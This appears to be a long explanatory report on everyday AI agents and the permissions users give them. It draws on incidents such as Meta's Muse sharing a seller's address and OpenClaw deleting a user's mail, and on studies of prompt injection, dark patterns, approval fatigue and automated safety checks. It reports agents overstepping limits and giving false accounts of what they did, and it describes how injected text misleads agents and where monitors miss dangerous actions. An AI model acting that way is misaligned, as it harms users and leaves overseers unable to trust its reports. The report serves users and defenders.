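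According to the message Muse later sent to Robb, the buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm and wrote several times, but nobody came down. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!" He left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. SMARTmania's Czech report *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* (2026) adds that the buyer had sent a photo of the entrance, and that Muse apologised to him in Robb's name before telling Robb anything. TechRadar's *You gotta never do that again* reports that the buyer had driven half an hour.

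Robb found out late that night. He told Muse not to agree to a pickup without checking with him, and Muse promised to follow that rule. He then posted the screenshots and wrote that the agent had given people his address and agreed to a "lowball price".

David Singleton, an executive on Meta's Muse team, replied on X that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He wrote that in similar cases Meta had consistently found that Muse "was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Robb disputed this, saying that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*).

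Robb then went through the records with Meta's team and changed his account of what had happened, saying he had given Muse permission to share the address without realising it. Engadget quotes him as saying that the message went to "everyone that gave me an offer", so the man at the door was probably not the only stranger who received his address. Meta said its review had found no breach of its privacy rules. According to Robb, the company also promised to explain more clearly what the permission covers.

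Robb's revised account is the best evidence in the case because he had an interest in blaming the agent but gave up that explanation after seeing the records. It also shows that his first complaint and Singleton's answer could both be correct. Muse had asked for permission at the start of the day, but only about messages in general, not about this buyer, this price or this evening. The details of the evening are less certain because the times come from the agent's own message to Robb, and the screenshots don't show why it acted as it did.

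Robb understood that "always" meant repeatedly, and he expected the agent to send routine replies without asking. His mistake was believing that it would still check with him before giving out his address or accepting an offer. He had approved a type of action, sending messages to buyers, and the address was part of the message. A seller on Marketplace can also agree to a price and a pickup by writing back, so his permission to send messages was in practice permission to make deals.

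From the phrase "allow always", a user learns how long the permission lasts, but not what the agent will send or to whom. A card worded roughly like this would have corrected both of Robb's beliefs: "Muse will send this reply, including your home address, to everyone who makes an offer. It may agree to a price and a pickup time without asking you." Showing the finished message with the street and house number filled in would also help, since people notice their own address more readily than the word "template". Better still, Meta could split the permission, so that a seller could let Muse answer questions about a keyboard's condition but still approve each pickup. Robb might have clicked through clearer wording anyway, but he would at least have had the information in front of him.

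Robb had also tried to limit the agent through instructions. He had set a minimum price for another item, but Muse seems to have suggested that he would take $100 less. Meta acknowledged that error to the Associated Press without explaining it. The new rule about pickups was also an instruction given in the chat, so it depends on the model following it each time. Revoking the "always" permission would be a firmer safeguard.

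The buyer had even less information than Robb and couldn't reliably tell which messages came from a person. Robb has proposed that Meta label the agent's replies "Sent By Muse". The two men later made up, and the buyer returned and bought something else. Robb, who lives in a building with security, told the Associated Press that the incident could have gone far worse if a stranger had turned up at a more vulnerable person's house.

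### The messages on Jason Aten's Mac

Robb found the permission he had forgotten, but Inc. columnist Jason Aten never found one. The dispute outlined in the last section depends on whether Aten's permission existed.

Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace* (2026), another Czech report, sets out his evidence. On 19 September Muse sent Aten an idea for an article that came from a private conversation with a colleague in Apple's Messages app. The notification also mentioned an editor's note about a Monday deadline. When Aten asked the agent how it knew, it answered that it had read the notification banners on his screen.

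Aten didn't think banners could account for so much detail, so he examined the message database on his Mac. Muse's synchronisation had reached row 187,462, which he took to mean that it had processed thousands of items from his message history. The row number supports his claim that Muse read more than what was on the screen, but it doesn't show how Muse gained access, and Aten may have misunderstood what the number means.

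Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone replied on 30 September that the Messages connection is "entirely opt-in". It requires both Full Disk Access, which gives an app access to protected files on a Mac, and the Messages connector in Muse. Aten says that Full Disk Access was off and that Muse didn't appear in the Mac's list of apps for that setting. Without an independent examination of the computer, a forgotten permission, a confusing screen and a software fault all remain possible. Aten's account is the only evidence of what was on his screen when he set up the app. Meta's answer describes how the product should work but doesn't prove that it worked that way on his Mac.

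Both sides agree that Muse gave Aten a wrong explanation. Singleton acknowledged this, and that the banners were not how Muse got the information. Yet Meta's checklist for new users, published in November, advises them to ask Muse what it has access to, a question similar to the one Aten had asked his agent. The answer may not match the real settings. The list of permissions in Muse's settings is a better source, or, on a Mac, Apple's own list under "Privacy & Security", because neither depends on the agent's description of itself.

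### What revoking takes back

Revoking a permission stops the agent from using it again, but doesn't undo what the agent has already done or erase what it has read. Bagheri told KSL that there is "no taking back" data an agent has seen, and that it can be unclear how developers store it.

A user who wants to withdraw access from Muse can open the "Manage permissions" list, which shows earlier approvals for each app and website. There the user can cancel a single "always allow" without losing the connection. Disconnecting the service ends Muse's access to the account. Neither step necessarily clears the agent's memory, so the user should review that separately or tell Muse to forget a person or a topic. As a last resort, a full reset deletes the chat history, files and active tasks, and Starry Hope warns that it cannot be reversed.

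A user can turn off memory sharing between a dot and ChatGPT, but information the dot has already received stays until someone deletes it. OpenAI accepts requests to delete personal information, although people's rights differ by country, as KSL notes.

If Ruth stopped using Muse after a month, she would therefore have to disconnect Gmail and then deal with Muse's memory. She should also change any passwords she had given it and check the connected apps in her Google account, because Google can cancel a token even if the agent's maker has left it active.

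None of these controls affects information that other people already have. Robb largely disconnected Muse from his apps after the sale, but everyone who received the template still has his address. Users can best limit this kind of disclosure before the agent sends its first message, which is also when they know least about how it behaves.

### Research on permission screens

People accepted software permissions without reading them long before they used AI agents. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. At that time, Android listed an app's permissions just before installation, and users had to accept all of them or do without the app. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular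 permissions meant.

The participants were ordinary phone users, which makes the study more relevant to Ruth than most research on supervising agents. But the figures are from 2012, and phones no longer use the screen it studied in the same form. Phones now usually ask permission when an app first needs something, such as the camera, and the owner can refuse that one request. Muse's cards resemble this newer design, so people may well read them more often than the old lists.

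However, agent permissions are probably harder to understand than phone permissions. A phone permission gives access to something specific, such as the camera or the contacts. An agent's permission often covers a type of action whose content nobody has decided yet. Robb could have read the whole card and still not known that a message to a buyer might contain a promise to be at home.

There is little direct evidence about agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop in Valencia in March 2026, where 30 experts from universities, industry and government discussed the risks of agents. It says the field has "not yet been systematically examined through the lens of user-focused security and privacy". The workshop collected expert opinion without testing users, so it can't show how many people misunderstand a request like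 the one Robb accepted. An experiment could measure this fairly simply by asking people, just after they press "always allow", what the agent may now do.

Jenkins and colleagues also say that for oversight to be effective, the person in charge must have the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and a procedure to follow when something goes wrong. They were thinking mainly of organisations, but the list fits Robb's case well. It was his account, so he had the authority, and he could have refused the request or chosen "one time". But he lacked the information, both when he gave permission and on the evening of the sale, when Muse contacted him only after the buyer had left.

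## Why agents do things the user did not intend

Robb's agent gave out his address under a permission whose scope he hadn't understood. Agents also do unwanted things when the user does understand the permissions. The instruction may leave out something the agent needs, or it may disappear from the agent's working text partway through a long job. A page or message that the agent reads may also lead it to do something other than what the user asked.

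### Instructions that leave things open

An agent has to fill in whatever its user leaves out, and it often does so without asking. A journalist asked Operator, OpenAI's former browser agent, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen with his card for about $31. Another person asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to clean up a computer desktop and lost a folder holding some 15 years of family photographs. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took both cases from public databases of AI incidents and sorted 695 incidents into 12 overlapping kinds of failure. The most common, with 261 incidents, was a system going beyond what its user had asked. But 170 of those involved systems that did little on their own, and the databases contain only failures that became public. The count therefore can't show how often an email agent oversteps.

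In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) use the term "blind goal-directedness" for an agent's tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether it is possible, safe or sensible in the circumstances. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, tests for this tendency with 90 tasks on a simulated desktop computer with ordinary programs for mail, documents and browsing. Nine AI models attempted the tasks, with at most 15 steps per task. Another model judged from the record of each run whether the agent had set out to do the undesirable thing and whether it had finished. On a sample of 48 runs, this judge agreed with human reviewers about 94% of the time.

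The tasks cover three patterns, with 30 tasks each. The percentages are averages over the nine models.

| Pattern | Example | Agent set out to do it | Agent completed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the context | Post the text of a file as a comment on someone's page; the file contains a death threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Guessing when the request is ambiguous | Run "a script" that tidies a folder; there are two, and the wrong one deletes every file | 74.0% | 42.6% |
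| Pursuing a contradictory or impossible goal | Protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them | 87.4% | 28.9% |
| All tasks | | 80.8% | 41.3% |

The completion rate is lowest in the third pattern because nearly half of those tasks can't be done. Ruth's request to move "Thursday's meeting" belongs to the second pattern. In such tasks, agents made up email addresses and transfer amounts that the user hadn't supplied. The first pattern also includes ordinary requests. When asked to share meeting notes with colleagues, an agent sent the whole document, including the user's private remarks.

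The researchers revised the tasks after trial runs until they reliably provoked the behaviour, so these rates don't mean that four out of five everyday requests go wrong. The benchmark is more useful for comparing models and showing how the failures happen. Claude Opus 4 set out to do the undesirable thing least often (63.3%), and DeepSeek-R1 most often (95.5%). Two small models completed few of the harmful actions, mainly because they weren't capable enough.

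In some runs, the agent wrote only about where to click, not whether to go ahead. In others, the agent identified the problem and continued anyway. One agent wrote that a file setting was insecure, named a safer one, and then applied the insecure setting. Another noted that a 20,000-gigabyte partition wouldn't fit on a 54-gigabyte disk, but tried to create it because the user had asked. Users therefore can't assume that an agent will act on the warnings it writes.

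Shayegani and colleagues also tried adding a caution to the agents' standing instructions, telling them to pause and reflect before each step. The share of tasks in which Claude Opus 4 set out to do the undesirable thing fell from 63.3% to 21.1%, and the share for GPT-4.1 fell from 84.4% to 44.4%. Most other models improved less. These are large improvements for a few sentences of text, but Claude Opus 4 still set out to do the undesirable thing in about one task in five.

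The newest of the nine models, GPT-5, dates from August 2025. Tests of later models have used different tasks, so we can't tell from them whether the BLIND-ACT rates have fallen. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 tasks for *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* in which the instruction is harmless and the danger appears only during the work. A task counted as a failure if any one of three attempts caused harm. By this strict standard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 73% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 nearly half. Harm became much rarer when the researchers rewrote the instructions to make the harmful purpose obvious, so the models' caution seems to depend heavily on the opening request. The researchers also found that this caution mostly took effect in the first few steps and rarely returned later.

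*Agent Meltdowns* (2026) includes a small test of a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, in the programming tool Claude Code. In 53 of 80 runs, the agent did or attempted at least one thing that the researchers rated as medium or high in severity. Half of the runs used a mode that keeps the agent working towards a goal, and those runs produced 52 such behaviours, compared with 39 in the others. This suggests that telling an agent to persist can make it overstep more often. However, the test used only four environments, which seem to have been built around obstacles such as a missing web page, and it provides little evidence about email.

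### What first-time users expect

Users' ideas about how agents work also affect what they ask for. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people in the United States use an agent for the first time. Participants used Operator or Manus, another general-purpose agent, and had 20 minutes for each of two tasks from a set of three: planning a holiday, making slides and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal development. Twenty-five had at least a bachelor's degree and 20 used AI tools daily or almost daily, so they weren't typical email users. Most managed the tasks reasonably well and liked the agents, but the researchers recorded several misunderstandings.

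Some participants thought they should give the agent one step at a time, so they typed only the first step. The agent treated that step as the whole task and began carrying it out. When the task is making slides, this wastes a few minutes. But if Ruth typed "delete the newsletters", intending to say next which ones to keep, the agent might delete all of them before she finished her second sentence.

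Others believed that their first message had to be perfect. Manus accepts new instructions while it is working, but some participants missed this or worried that another message would make it lose its progress. Several preferred to start over rather than ask for a correction.

The "Take Over" button caused a different kind of confusion. It temporarily gives the user control of the agent's browser, for example to sign in to an account. When Operator prompted one participant to take over and sign in to Google Slides, she thought she was supposed to make the slides herself. She complained that it was "throwing the job back at me".

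Participants also misjudged why an agent had stalled. Fourteen ran into at least one technical error. Operator often froze without an error message, possibly because websites were blocking automated visitors. Some people blamed the security settings on their own computers, and others blamed themselves. They kept rewording the request, which couldn't fix the problem, until the interviewer stepped in.

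Users are only partly responsible for these problems, because agents can also fail to ask for details they need. One participant asked for slides about bats and got little more than a series of pictures, as if he were an expert who could talk over them. Another pointed out that the agent never asked how many beds he wanted in his hotel room. A third said that the missing information is obvious to a person, so the agent "doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". Colleagues' questions help people notice what they have forgotten to mention, and users lose that help when an agent doesn't ask any.

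### Summer Yue's inbox

A careful instruction can also fail, as Summer Yue found in February 2026. Yue was director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where her job was to make AI systems do what people intend. She had been trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and can direct through a messaging app. It had sorted a small test inbox without trouble for some weeks before she connected it to her real one.

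Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced the account of a user who told an agent to check her inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting her mail despite this clear instruction.

Yue's explanation involves the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The harness adds every message the agent reads to this window, so a large mailbox can fill it before the job is done. OpenClaw then replaces the older part of the conversation with a short summary, a step called compaction. If the summary leaves out a condition attached to the task, the model has no access to that condition in later rounds, though it may still have the goal of clearing the inbox.

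Yue says this happened to her instruction. Her test inbox had been too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of good results couldn't have revealed the problem. Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes her admitting that it was a "rookie mistake" and that she had become overconfident.

She noticed the deletions as they happened and tried to stop them from her phone. Her screenshots show her asking at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". Between her messages, the agent ran more commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. She had to run to the Mac mini running OpenClaw. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she stopped it there by shutting down all its processes. By then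 it had deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026).

Her messages may have failed because of how she phrased them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* relays a claim by readers that OpenClaw has a built-in command, the single word "stop". If they are right, the harness would have acted on that word directly but passed "STOP OPENCLAW" to the model to interpret like any other message, a difference few people would guess.

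Yue's account of the lost instruction is plausible, since OpenClaw's documentation, as quoted by TechBriefly, describes the same kind of summarising. When Yue confronted the agent afterwards, it replied that it had "violated" her instructions. This seems odd if they were no longer in its text, but a model can generate a fitting apology from the angry messages she had sent by then. Muse's false explanation to Jason Aten is another reason not to treat an agent's account of itself as evidence.

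An agent can also break a rule that is still in its text, as happened in some of the BLIND-ACT runs. Wang and colleagues describe a similar case from July 2025, in which a programming agent from the company Replit deleted a business's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. They argue that a prohibition typed into a prompt is only a request, which the agent weighs against other requests. This seems right, so preventing compaction would solve only part of the problem. Yue's rule needed to be enforced by something other than the model, such as a permission that let the agent read mail but not delete it.

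Wang and colleagues write that her messages were "irreversibly deleted". That may be too strong, because the command in the screenshot moved mail to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps it for 30 days.

### Pages designed to mislead

Websites can also influence an agent's actions through dark patterns, which are designs that steer visitors towards choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Examples include a pre-ticked box, a confusingly worded question and an extra item added to the basket. Companies designed these tricks for people, but agents now encounter them too.

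In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each containing one of 16 dark patterns. In the study's first phase, six agents used the sites on their own. Two of them, Operator and Claude Computer Use, were products made to operate a screen. The other four were general AI models connected to a browser by additional software.

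The agents avoided many of the tricks, but usually without any sign that they recognised them. For instance, an agent that picks the first reasonably priced item isn't affected by a message that another item is about to sell out. More worryingly, agents sometimes noticed a trick and did nothing about it. Two of them noted that a box for sharing personal information was already ticked and left it that way, one reasoning that it didn't need to change the setting. In a different task, one of the two, Claude 3.7, saw a duplicate item in the basket and went to the checkout anyway. Removing the item would have taken an extra step that wasn't part of the task. Only Operator and Claude Computer Use stopped to ask the user about sensitive steps such as accepting terms of service.

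In the second phase, 22 people each did eight tasks by themselves and supervised Operator on another eight. Almost all had a university degree, and their average age was about 31. They supervised by watching a recording of Operator, which they could pause, allow to continue, or skip if they disagreed.

People working alone often fell for the same tricks as the agents, but for different reasons. They skimmed pages for anything that stood out, and they accepted demands to create an account because so many sites require one. They were better than the agents at noticing a wrong result. When a site slipped an extra item into the basket, 70% of them caught it.

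Tang and colleagues report that supervision made people less likely to fall for the trick in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their detailed figures show an improvement in only ten. In four others, everyone avoided the trick both alone and while supervising. In the remaining two, people did worse when supervising. The table gives some of these results and what Operator did in the first phase.

| Trick | People who avoided it alone | People who avoided it while supervising | Operator in the first phase |
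|---|---|---|---|
| Extra item in the basket | 70.0% | 100.0% | Avoided it |
| False impression of what other customers do | 100.0% | 90.9% | Avoided it |
| Harmful option chosen in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% | Stopped to ask |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% | Stopped to ask |
| Pressure to disclose personal information | 25.0% | 50.0% | Stopped to ask |
| Important information in disguise | 20.0% | 33.3% | Stopped to ask |
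| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% | Stopped to ask |

Each percentage is based on roughly a dozen people or fewer, so one person's choice can change it by about nine percentage points. Still, the pattern across all 16 tasks is clear. Operator had avoided 11 of the tricks without help, and on each of those, more than 90% of the supervised tasks ended well. On the five where Operator had stopped to ask, leaving the decision to the person, the rate was between 25% and 82%. Some of the apparent benefit of supervision therefore probably came from Operator's own choices.

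Many supervisors ended a task as soon as the agent did anything unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. This protected them even when they hadn't spotted the trick, but it also left the task unfinished.

Supervision also had drawbacks. Participants tended to look only at the item the agent had selected. One said that because the agent had clicked one, "I did not even see other ones". They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone, a small difference in a study of this size. It was tiring to follow the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen at the same time. Participants also felt less in control, perhaps partly because they were watching a recording and couldn't click on the page.

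A scam shop exists to collect payments or card details for goods that will never arrive. A person may become suspicious if the price is too good. A first-time user in the study by Shome and colleagues saw a Fiat 500 for rent at $10 a day and wondered how the company made any money. An agent told to find the lowest price might put that offer at the top of its list.

Ding and colleagues tested a related danger, fake pages that ask visitors for their login details. An agent failed only if it caused harm, for example by submitting the details. Just opening the page counted as safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 75% of these tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 in about 58%. The researchers note that many of the dangers in this part of the test, including the fake pages, would have been visually obvious to a person.

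### Prompt injection

Dark patterns and scam shops mislead an agent about its options. In prompt injection, someone places new instructions for the agent in an email, a web page or a shared file. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* lists a hidden prompt in an incoming message among the risks of letting Claude handle mail. Tom's Hardware reports that readers gave Yue the same warning.

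The sender of an injected instruction doesn't need the account owner's password, because the agent already has access. If Ruth's agent can only read her mail, the instruction might make it give her a false summary. If it can also send mail, the instruction might make it forward a private letter to a stranger. She may never see the text that caused this, since she uses the agent partly to avoid opening every message.

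Prompt injection is hard to prevent because the model has to work out each time which parts of the text it receives are instructions to follow and which are only information. Developers can train it to do this more reliably, but an attacker can keep trying different messages until one works. A filter that looks for suspicious wording has the same difficulty, because a legitimate forwarded email from the user's accountant may contain the words "please send me the file".

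The test by Ding and colleagues included 50 tasks in which a misleading pop-up appeared. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the pop-up in 94% of them, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 44%. The gap between two models from the same company suggests that progress is possible, but even 44% is far too high for an agent with access to a bank account. Across the whole test, adding safety instructions or a purpose-built defence gave only limited protection.

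For this reason, developers also put protections outside the model. Operator's policy was to ask the user before certain sensitive actions. Meta's Muse has a second agent, Sentinel, and other companies use automated checks, which also make errors. These measures can stop some harmful actions even after an injected instruction has misled the agent. They don't ensure that the agent summarizes a message accurately, because it can give a false summary without taking any action that needs approval.

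### What a user can do

A better instruction describes the whole task, including what the agent should leave alone and when it should stop. Anthropic's *Clean up promotional emails* gives an example for a Gmail inbox. It tells Claude not to flag messages from real people, anything with an attachment or anything from the user's company, and to show a list by sender before deleting. Ruth could write something similar:

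"Archive newsletters and advertisements from before this month. Leave anything from a person, from my bank or with an attachment. Show me the list before you move anything. Then suggest two times on Friday for Thursday's ten o'clock call with my supplier, and don't write to him until I've chosen one."

This takes a minute longer to write than "clear my inbox and move Thursday's meeting", but it specifies which meeting she means and what "clear" covers. She could also tell the agent to ask if anything is unclear. The BLIND-ACT results suggest that a general caution helps, although the researchers put theirs in the agents' standing instructions rather than in the user's message. If the agent misunderstands, she can usually correct it in the same conversation. If it freezes, she should check whether it is waiting for her to sign in before rewording her request.

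This wording won't protect Ruth if the agent loses it. Important rules should be enforced through permissions where the product allows it. Ruth could give the agent read-only access while it prepares its suggestions, then archive the messages herself. For a large mailbox, she could ask for one month at a time in a new conversation, repeating the rule each time, so that each conversation is less likely to exceed the agent's length limit. A trial on 50 messages is useful, but the agent may behave differently with 50,000.

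Before she needs to stop the agent, she should also find the control that actually stops it, check whether it works from her phone, and learn how to disconnect the account. Cancelling an agent's access on Google's own settings page doesn't depend on the agent reading a message. Yue might have been able to do this from her phone if OpenClaw was using a token Google had issued.

Users can do less about misleading material, because they can't inspect everything an agent reads, but they can limit what it is able to do afterwards. An agent that summarises mail from strangers doesn't need permission to send mail, and one that compares prices doesn't need a saved credit card. Ruth can choose the shop herself, or at least check its address before the agent enters any details. Before paying, she should look at the basket, the ticked boxes and the other products on the page, since people supervising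 an agent tend to see only what it has clicked.

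## Approval prompts and the automated checks that replace them

An approval prompt makes an agent ask before it acts, so the user can stop it if it has misread an instruction or followed a hidden one. This works only if the user reads the prompt and can tell from it that something is wrong. Tests from 2026 suggest that people often approve harmful actions when prompted. Anthropic has begun to replace many of its prompts with an automated check, in which a second AI system reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it rates as risky. Most of the evidence comes from programming.

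### What triggers a prompt

Most products decide when an agent must ask for approval by the type of action. In Claude Code's Manual mode, according to Anthropic's manual page *Choose a permission mode*, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, but can read files in the project folder without asking. Users can also write their own rules about when it must ask. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* calls for explicit rules for deletion, messages to outsiders, payments, passwords and permission changes, though not the same rule for all of them. A shop owner might want to approve every payment but review deleted items only once a week.

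A rule based on the type of action treats important and trivial emails alike. Ruth's agent would ask before sending "Thanks, got it" just as it would before accepting a supplier's new price. Some products therefore use an AI model to decide when to ask, as Muse does under "Ask for some actions", but the user gets no prompt if the model misses a risk.

Agents also stop when they can't continue. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, tried out nine agents and found that they usually paused because they lacked something, such as a password or payment details. The agents rarely asked whether their work so far was correct, so a lack of prompts doesn't mean a task is going well.

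### What the prompt shows and leaves out

Osaurus' *Computer Use*, a help page for a desktop agent, describes a fairly complete approval prompt. It shows the app, the action, what the agent will click and any text it will type.

Even a complete card shows only one step. If Ruth's agent asks to email the supplier, the card may not show where it found his address or what it did in the previous ten steps. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approve or deny a programming agent's commands. One command, "npm run analyze", runs a project script named "analyze", which in the game sends data to an outside server. A log just above the prompt showed this, but players approved the command 64.7% of the time. Robb had a similar problem when selling his keyboard, because he approved replies from a template that contained his address.

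The right answer can also depend on facts about the user that aren't on the card. In the game, 45.9% of players let the agent read a settings file. This is harmless unless the programmer keeps passwords in that file, in which case it exposes them.

An agent can also describe a step incorrectly. In a preliminary study with eight people, Zhou and colleagues saw an agent list "click July 4th" among its completed steps while its screenshot showed 9 July selected. An approval prompt that relies on the agent's own description could contain the same error. A safer prompt would take the date directly from the command the software is about to run.

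### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that people stop paying close attention to what they approve because they have already approved so much. Suppose Ruth gets 30 prompts a week. In the first week she reads them all, and they are all fine. Reading each one takes ten seconds and never changes her answer. Pressing "approve" lets the work continue, while refusing means she has to explain what she wants instead. After a month, she presses the button when the prompt appears and reads the recipient's name afterwards, if at all. Each shortcut is fairly reasonable because the next prompt is probably harmless, but she will treat a harmful one the same way.

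Mitchell and colleagues connect this to research on fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. People use the fast kind for routine decisions and don't easily switch in the middle of a task. They are also more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. Approval prompts have this effect because they present an action the agent has already chosen, which the user only has to approve.

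*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which the user's attention is a limited resource, and concludes that asking for approval too often can reduce safety. The model also covers attackers who trigger many prompts to wear the reviewer down.

A different form of question might help. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) cites earlier research showing that an interruption helps only if it makes people think rather than click out of habit. For Ruth's request, a prompt could ask her to choose between Thursday's two meetings, which she couldn't do by pressing "OK".

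Anthropic's usage data fit this account, though they don't prove it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent accept 97% of permission prompts; in March the company reported 93%. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfectly careful user would accept nearly all of them, and the acceptance rate alone can't distinguish careful users from careless ones.

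The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Users may reject a safe plan because they want something different, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of judgement. Still, users have to read at least some of a plan to object to it. Claude also presents a plan once, at the start, and describes it in terms of the user's goal, whereas a command prompt may follow dozens of others.

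Many users also turn the prompts off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission prompts. Without an automated check, then, an agent's actions often get no review.

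### How an automated check works

Claude Code's check is part of a setting called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes how it handles an action:

1. Actions that can do little damage skip the check. These include reading files, searching, and editing files inside the project, where programmers can restore an earlier version.
2. For any other action, the check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. The software removes the agent's explanations and everything the agent has read.
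3. A fast first stage answers only yes or no, and Anthropic tuned it to block when in doubt. In a test on 10,000 real actions by the company's staff, it flagged 8.5% of harmless ones.
4. A slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions and releases most of the false alarms. Only 0.4% of harmless actions remained blocked.
5. If the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the user has to decide.

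A separate scanner looks for prompt injections in the material the agent reads and attaches a warning to anything suspicious.

The check gets so little text because an agent can generate persuasive reasons for a bad action, and a web page can contain instructions meant for any AI model that reads it. Withholding both keeps them from misleading the check directly, but it also removes useful context. If Ruth's agent were about to email an address, such a check could compare the action with her request but couldn't tell whether the address came from her contacts or from a stranger's message.

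The second stage also releases some actions it should have blocked. Anthropic tested the check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of them, and both stages together missed 17%, or about nine cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" some work, and the check treated this as consent to overwrite the shared history of the code. A request to "clear my inbox" could similarly be treated as consent to delete emails.

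An exact instruction therefore matters more under an automated check than under manual approval. If Ruth gets an approval prompt, she can clarify a vague request when the agent misreads it. An automated check can compare the action only with her original words.

### The study of 1,053 testers

To compare its automated check with human review, Anthropic paid a research company to recruit 1,053 professional testers, who worked with the agent in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that it was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated check.

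The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the check blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when they met it early in the session, but about 5% of the time once they had answered 50 or more prompts. The check's block rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other numbers in this table come from subtraction.

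| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a product had required approval from both the person and the automated check, it would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The check alone stopped 89.0% and the person alone stopped 13.6%, so adding the person to the check gains about half a percentage point.

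Testers refused 13.6% of all commands. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, but they refused only six. They probably noticed mainly the most obvious dangers, which the check also blocked, so they were less useful as second reviewers than people who noticed different dangers would have been.

However, the calculation applies only to people who review every command. Someone who saw only the three or four actions a week with the least certain check results would have less reason to approve them automatically. Anthropic didn't test that arrangement, which might be the most useful one for ordinary users.

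### How far to trust the result

Anthropic designed the check, paid for the study and published it in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default. The company also benefits if people leave its agents running for longer. It reports that, among its business customers, auto mode users produce about 25% more finished pieces of code. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but no outside group has repeated the experiment.

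The low score for people may partly reflect the setting. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had no files to lose, and they might reasonably have assumed that no command could do real harm in a study environment. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Ruth would probably check a prompt about her own customers more closely, but she would have to be much more careful than the testers to close a gap of 75 percentage points.

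The 17% and 5% figures come from different people at different points in a session, because each tester met only one dangerous command. If testers who clicked quickly were also more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt, some of the fall would come from their larger share of the testers remaining. Fatigue is the more obvious explanation, but the article doesn't say how the researchers chose when each tester would see the dangerous command.

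It also doesn't include the number of harmless commands the check blocked in the same sessions. A check that blocked every command would score 100% on dangerous ones and be useless. The 0.4% rate from March makes overblocking an unlikely explanation, though that rate comes from an earlier version and from Anthropic's own staff.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But these rates don't cover unflagged sessions. If the safety system flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, for example, auto mode will look safer than it is. Users also chose their own mode, and some may have picked manual approval because their work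 was riskier, as Anthropic recommends.

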